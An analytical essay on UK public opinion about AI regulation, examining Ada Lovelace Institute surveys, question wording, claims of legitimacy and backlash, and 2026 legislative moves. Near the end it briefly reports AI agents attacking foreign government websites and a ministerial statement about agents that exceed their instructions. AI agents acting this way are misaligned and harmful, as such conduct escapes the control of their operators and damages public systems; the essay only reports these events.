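The 2023 review acknowledges that the trade-off depends on context, including how mechanical the decision is, how serious its consequences are, whether the person gets another chance and whether they could act on the information. This makes the broad claim hard to defend, and the review doesn't mention how the jurors voted or the direction of the slider results. The Ada Lovelace Institute's report on the first Ada–Turing wave is less accurate still. It says the same juries found that people prioritise explainability over accuracy, but at least 86% of jurors prioritised accuracy in both healthcare scenarios. A narrower claim would fit all three studies: people value explanations, and in some settings outside healthcare many would give up some accuracy to get them.

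By the review's criteria, tax fraud looks more like the criminal justice scenario than the medical ones, because a wrongly flagged person can use an explanation to prove their innocence. None of the three studies tested a tax-fraud scenario, but the review cites a German survey about AI in tax-fraud decisions, in which participants valued several ethical principles, including fairness and privacy, about equally. Like the ratings out of 5, these results show how much people value each principle, but not what they would give up for it.

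### Who can put a mistake right

People can accept an automated decision without an explanation and still want someone to be accountable for it. Most of the jurors chose the unexplained system in the stroke and kidney scenarios, but these were also the scenarios in which they asked who would be responsible for a wrong decision.

The Ada–Turing survey asked respondents to choose, from a list, any measures that "would make you more comfortable with AI technologies being used". In 2022, 62% chose "laws and regulations that prohibit certain uses of technologies" and give guidance on AI as a whole, 59% chose "clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision", and 54% chose clear explanations of how AI works. In 2024, 72% chose laws and regulations, 65% chose appeal procedures and 61% chose information on how AI had made decisions about them.

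The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) presents the 65% as support for a right to appeal. This is plausible, but someone can believe in the right without feeling more comfortable with AI. The same caution applies to the figure for laws.

A right of appeal would be little use to the flagged taxpayer unless HMRC told them about the flag. The official hearing the appeal would also need to see the evidence and have the authority to overrule the system. Even then, the appeal would achieve little if the official simply trusted the flag. In 2024, 60% of respondents worried that AI in welfare assessment would lead to overreliance on technology at the expense of professional judgement. After a successful appeal, HMRC would have to correct its records and tell any other body it had told about the suspicion. Some participants in the workshops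 that Woodruff and colleagues ran feared that institutions would pass a wrong decision between them and leave the person with no way to escape it.

Appeals also help only the people who make them. If the system wrongly flagged thousands of people and a few hundred appealed, HMRC could correct all their cases and leave the fault in place. The Citizens' Biometrics Council wanted an independent body to oversee biometrics, with penalties in proportion to the breach, and the pandemic jurors wanted citizens to sit on the body that oversees data. Such a regulator could look for patterns across the appeals and order HMRC to repair the system or stop using it.

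## How the Institute argues from public attitudes to policy

The Citizens' Biometrics Council and the pandemic jurors asked for changes that only government can make. The Ada Lovelace Institute uses findings like theirs, along with its surveys, to argue that government should make them. Step by step, the argument is:

1. The public want stronger, independent regulation of data and AI.
2. Policy that departs from what the public want lacks legitimacy and risks a backlash.
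3. Government should therefore legislate, create independent oversight and give the public a lasting part in decisions.

In the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2022 review, Peppin wrote that moves to deregulate data "would not achieve public support", and that innovation needs public trust to have a "social licence". The final, milder recommendation was that government, academia, industry and civil society should build public participation into future data regulation. It didn't propose a particular law.

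In the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 review, Field Reid and colleagues added that people want regulation with "teeth", such as the penalties the Citizens' Biometrics Council asked for. They also referred policymakers to "Regulating AI in the UK", an Institute report from the same year that argued for involving the public and civil society in regulation. The title of Parker's article on the 2025 synthesis, "License to build", echoes the idea of a social licence.

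Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, made the argument most fully, drawing on a late-2025 poll of 1,928 UK adults. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful AI models. About 18 months after the election, the government had not proposed a bill, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had just ruled out a "big all-encompassing" one. Parker called this a "severe misalignment" with public opinion and wanted the law to ensure that AI is "safe before sale".

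### Whether people want more regulation

The clearest evidence of public demand for regulation comes from Doteveryone's 2020 survey, which predates the poll. In that survey, 58% of respondents thought there was too little regulation of the technology sector, and only 2% thought there was too much. Some 64% wanted government to regulate online services more heavily, even if small businesses found it harder to make money or consumers had fewer choices.

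Other results in the 2022 review are much less clear. The government's tracker survey found people almost evenly split on whether there was enough regulation of the digital sector (31% to 30%), with about four in ten taking neither side. Only 26% said they knew at least a fair amount about digital regulation. In surveys by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the share who agreed that current law sufficiently protects personal information rose from 33% in 2019 to 49% in 2020, then fell to 42% in 2021. The main data protection law hardly changed in those years, so the answers probably reflect people's general mood about data more than a judgement of the law.

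These results don't contradict Doteveryone's, because someone who thinks current law is good enough may still object to weakening it. The government was considering looser rules when Peppin was writing, so the most relevant finding was that almost nobody thought there was too much regulation. The evidence that people wanted *more* regulation was weaker, and it was unclear what type they wanted. In a 2020 study that Peppin cites, Hartman and colleagues asked people to compare ways of managing data, and a public regulator came second to a "personal data store" that would give individuals direct control. Peppin acknowledged that researchers still had to find out what the public meant by "better" regulation.

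The 2025 poll partly filled that gap. Parker reports that 89% of respondents considered it important that AI is regulated independently, and 1% considered it not at all important. Similar shares supported giving government or regulators the power to halt the use of a harmful product (89%), remove it from public access (85%) and require safety testing (82%). These majorities show broad approval, but they are so similar that a minister could learn little from them about which power people would put first.

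### What the questions can show

Parker writes that the public "have never wanted regulation more". The evidence is that the share of people who said laws would make them more comfortable with AI rose to 72% between the two Ada–Turing waves. The rise is too large to be chance, since the margin of error on the difference between two samples of this size is about 2 points before weighting. But two waves are weak evidence for "never", and the question was about comfort with AI, not whether people wanted regulation.

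Respondents gave up nothing by ticking the option for laws, so someone fairly relaxed about AI might have ticked it without believing that Parliament needed to pass any. Some of the people most opposed to AI may not have ticked it. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports a poll of more than 2,000 adults for the innovation charity Nesta, in which 41% believed that AI is dangerous and that the public sector should not use it. Those people were not asking for regulation designed to make adoption easier.

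The late-2025 poll included more direct questions about policy, some of them worded as statements that people could agree or disagree with. Some respondents tend to agree with any statement, especially if they have no firm opinion, so this format usually exaggerates support. Researchers can check for the effect by giving half the sample the opposite statement. The table shows the four trade-offs that Parker describes.

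| What the statement put first | Cost it mentioned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that products are safe before rollout | Slower progress | 89% agreed |
| Restricting or banning some uses on ethical or social grounds | Lost economic benefit | Almost three-quarters agreed |
| Supporting UK AI companies | Not using more powerful foreign products | Fewer than a quarter disagreed |
| Keeping up with other countries | Lighter rules | 38% agreed |

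A tendency to agree with survey statements can't explain all of these results, because only 38% accepted lighter rules for the sake of international competition. The result on UK companies is harder to interpret because Parker gives the share who disagreed, whereas the other three results are shares who agreed, and many people may have chosen neither. Parker would need to give the share who agreed to support the heading for this result, "Sovereignty matters".

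The stated drawbacks were also vague. "Slows things down" could mean a delay of a month or ten years, and respondents didn't have to decide whether a hospital should wait two more years for a tool that finds cancers. Doteveryone's results suggest that mentioning drawbacks in general terms puts few people off, since more people supported heavier regulation with its disadvantages (64%) than thought there was too little regulation (58%), although the two questions covered slightly different things.

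Results can also depend on whether a question makes people choose between goals. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024) quotes Ayesha Bhatti, a policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, who found support for responsible AI development and "a similar level of support" for keeping the UK at the frontier of innovation. People can want both, but the Institute's question made them choose, and most respondents didn't choose keeping the UK at the frontier.

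Some press coverage made the poll's findings sound stronger. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* presents the 89% as support for an independent regulator "equipped with enforcement powers". In Parker's account, 89% thought independent regulation was important, and separate results covered the powers.

### Agreement across political lines

It would be misleading to say that "the public" want regulation if only one side of politics did. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility in *Artificial intelligence*, a chapter of the annual British Social Attitudes report. They placed people on two scales, left to right and libertarian to authoritarian, and compared their views of AI technologies and of regulation.

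Sippy and colleagues concluded that political orientation shapes how people see AI. Views on regulation differed less. According to NatCen, which publishes the series, around seven in ten people said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, and this view was common across political orientations. Similar shares of people on the left (52%) and right (50%) also thought that mental health chatbots would give faster access to support.

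This is good evidence that regulation appeals to more than one party's voters. But the figure appears to come from the second Ada–Turing wave, so it should not count as separate confirmation of the 72%. It also has the same limits as the comfort question. People on the left and right may both feel reassured by "laws and regulations" while imagining quite different laws, and the disagreement would emerge only when a government published a draft.

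### Legitimacy and backlash

Peppin's examples of backlash include the A-level grading algorithm of 2020 and the GP data programme of 2021. Exams had been cancelled because of the pandemic, and the algorithm adjusted the grades teachers in England had given their students. It lowered many of them, students protested, and the government abandoned the results. Mass opt-outs stalled the GP programme.

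Both cases show that a data scheme can collapse when the people it affects reject it. They are weaker evidence that stronger independent regulation would have prevented the collapse. Ofqual, the exams regulator that designed the grading algorithm, is formally independent of ministers, and data protection law already applied to the GP programme. Students and patients, however, had no say before the schemes were launched. The examples therefore support public participation better than they support a new AI law.

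They were also chosen because a backlash occurred. To estimate the risk, a researcher would also have to count the unpopular schemes that went ahead without much resistance.

By 2025 the Institute was putting more emphasis on adoption. As Greenberg reports, Field Reid warned that the gap between policy and public expectations risked a backlash. Nuala Polo, the Institute's UK public policy lead, told CIR Magazine that people who don't trust policy to protect them are less likely to adopt new technologies. Parker supports this with evidence about organisations that would use AI. In a study by the Royal College of General Practitioners and the Nuffield Trust, a large majority of GPs saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to adoption. Many police forces lacked the confidence to use newer biometric technology without clearer rules, and major insurers were trying to exclude AI risks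 from corporate policies.

This is a better argument than the one from backlash, because a GP who may be liable for a mistake has an obvious reason to wait for clear rules. But it hardly depends on public opinion, since doctors' uncertainty about the law would be a reason to clarify it even if patients had no view. An argument from adoption would also give ministers no reason to legislate if they could speed up adoption without new safeguards.

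### From opinion to a particular law

Even if the public clearly want regulation, someone still has to decide what it should contain. Organisations with different aims have found majorities for different programmes. In ControlAI's poll with YouGov, *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 71% supported a licensing regime and 73% favoured halting the rapid development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). ControlAI campaigns for such measures.

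The Tony Blair Institute's case for building trust starts from similar worries. The think tank's *What the UK Thinks About AI* found that 39% of adults saw AI as a risk for the economy and 20% saw it as an opportunity. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*, the think tank recommended safety testing, "proportionate regulation" and a national outreach programme. These proposals overlap with what the Ada Lovelace Institute wants, but the polling can't show which mix of rules and outreach is right.

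It isn't obvious that majority opinion should decide policy. Most people see police facial recognition as beneficial, but Black and Asian people are more likely to be concerned about it. The Institute doesn't accept that majority support gives the police a mandate to use it, and has argued for strict limits on biometrics.

In its 2023 review, the Institute asks policymakers to consider people's perspectives alongside the knowledge of policy professionals and technology developers. It holds that decisions about AI cannot be legitimate without "the views and experiences of those most impacted". On this account, legitimacy depends on whether the people affected had a proper hearing, so a government could listen to them and still decide against the majority. That is a more defensible idea of legitimacy than agreement with a poll. It also weakens the charge of "misalignment", because a difference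 between policy and polling doesn't by itself show that a policy is illegitimate.

### The case for involving the public

The Institute bases its case for deliberation on the limits of polling. In the 2022 review, Peppin points out that many of the open questions, such as what counts as a public benefit, depend on values and context and have no definitive answer. One such question is whether a company is using data responsibly if it improves a public service and raises its own market value in the process. A survey can count people's reactions to that question, while a citizens' assembly can spend several days discussing how much profit is acceptable and under what conditions, and then make a recommendation that an official could turn into a rule.

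The Citizens' Biometrics Council did this for one technology, and nine of its 30 recommendations were about regulation, legislation and oversight. Peppin wanted government to use such methods continually, alongside regular surveys, co-design and more experimental approaches such as randomised trials. The review noted that there was no mechanism at the time for continuing public involvement in data policy.

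People who take part in research often ask for more involvement. Participants in a public dialogue for the NHS AI Lab wanted their views given the same consideration as those of other stakeholders, and participants in the Institute's peer research objected that nobody had consulted or even informed them about new digital health services. Their requests are reasonable, but people who join a public dialogue probably care more about participation than most. Parker has broader evidence from the poll, in which the groups who thought AI was most likely to affect them badly, such as older people and those with less formal education, also felt least able to shape how government regulates it.

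Field Reid and colleagues warn that treating participation as a "tick-box exercise" puts trustworthiness, legitimacy and effectiveness at risk. For example, a department might convene a jury after signing a contract and then cite the jury as evidence of public support, even though the participants had no chance to change the decision.

The warning creates a difficulty for the Institute's own proposal. Participation may be token if ministers can ignore a jury, but a binding verdict would let a few dozen unelected people overrule Parliament. The NHS participants' request for equal consideration is a middle position, which in practice might mean that ministers convene the jury early and publish their reasons if they reject its advice.

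### Reporting opinion while campaigning

The Institute chooses which questions to ask about AI regulation, interprets the answers and uses them to press the government for new law. The late-2025 poll shows how close these roles can be. Hersey (2025) reports in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* that the results came out a day after the technology minister had effectively dismissed an overarching AI bill. The Institute must have planned the poll earlier, but the release also served as a response to the minister.

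The danger is in choices that readers can't easily see, such as which drawback to mention in a trade-off or whether to report agreement or disagreement, even if the numbers are right. The Institute has some good answers to the objection. It works with partners that don't share its campaigning role, including NatCen, and Peppin marks several interpretations in the 2022 review with phrases such as "in our view". Other organisations, including Doteveryone, have also found broadly similar results.

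The answers are strongest for the Ada–Turing survey, which has a random sample, outside partners and published reports on both waves, and weaker for the late-2025 poll, where the same organisation set the questions and wrote the argument. It seems fair to treat the Institute as an honest advocate and to give more weight to findings that others have reproduced.

### Influence, and UK law in late 2026

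Public bodies have used the Institute's work. The Geospatial Commission, a government body, and Sciencewise, a public dialogue programme, commissioned a dialogue on location data that the Institute helped to run in 2021. The ICO consulted the Citizens' Biometrics Council again in 2022 about its proposed guidance. Some members welcomed what the guidance said about consent, while others still worried that biometrics were becoming too widespread for consent to mean much. The Institute's 2025 survey was part of a programme funded by UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder. These examples show that the Institute has access to officials and regulators, but not that its work led them to change a rule.

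Influence on legislation is harder to find. In December 2025, Parker described the government as moving away from the Institute's recommendations. Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation* reports a similar complaint from March 2025, that in its AI Opportunities Action Plan the government accepted the need to protect people and foster trust but made no specific commitments on how to do it.

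Pressure to legislate grew in autumn 2026, mainly for other reasons. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, attributes it to an AI researcher's public resignation and to reports that AI agents had attacked government websites abroad. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports that members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, resisted a general law, saying there was no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK. A lawyer Breese quotes called this an overstatement, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material mainly risks being sued.

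On 12 October the government moved towards narrower legislation. In a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to legislate "wherever necessary" without relying on law alone. In a written statement to Parliament the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) proposed strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then going through the House of Lords. The changes might cover reporting near misses and investigating AI incidents. The statement refers to deepfakes, cyber attacks and agents that exceed their instructions, but doesn't mention opinion research or the Institute.

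A week later the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, with details to follow in secondary legislation. Smith (2026) objects in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

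The amendment and the late-2025 poll both address safety testing. But the bill is about cyber security and essential services such as health, energy and water, so it is not a general law on the use of AI to assess benefit claims or job applications. Narayan said the government would consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of essential services, but did not include the public.
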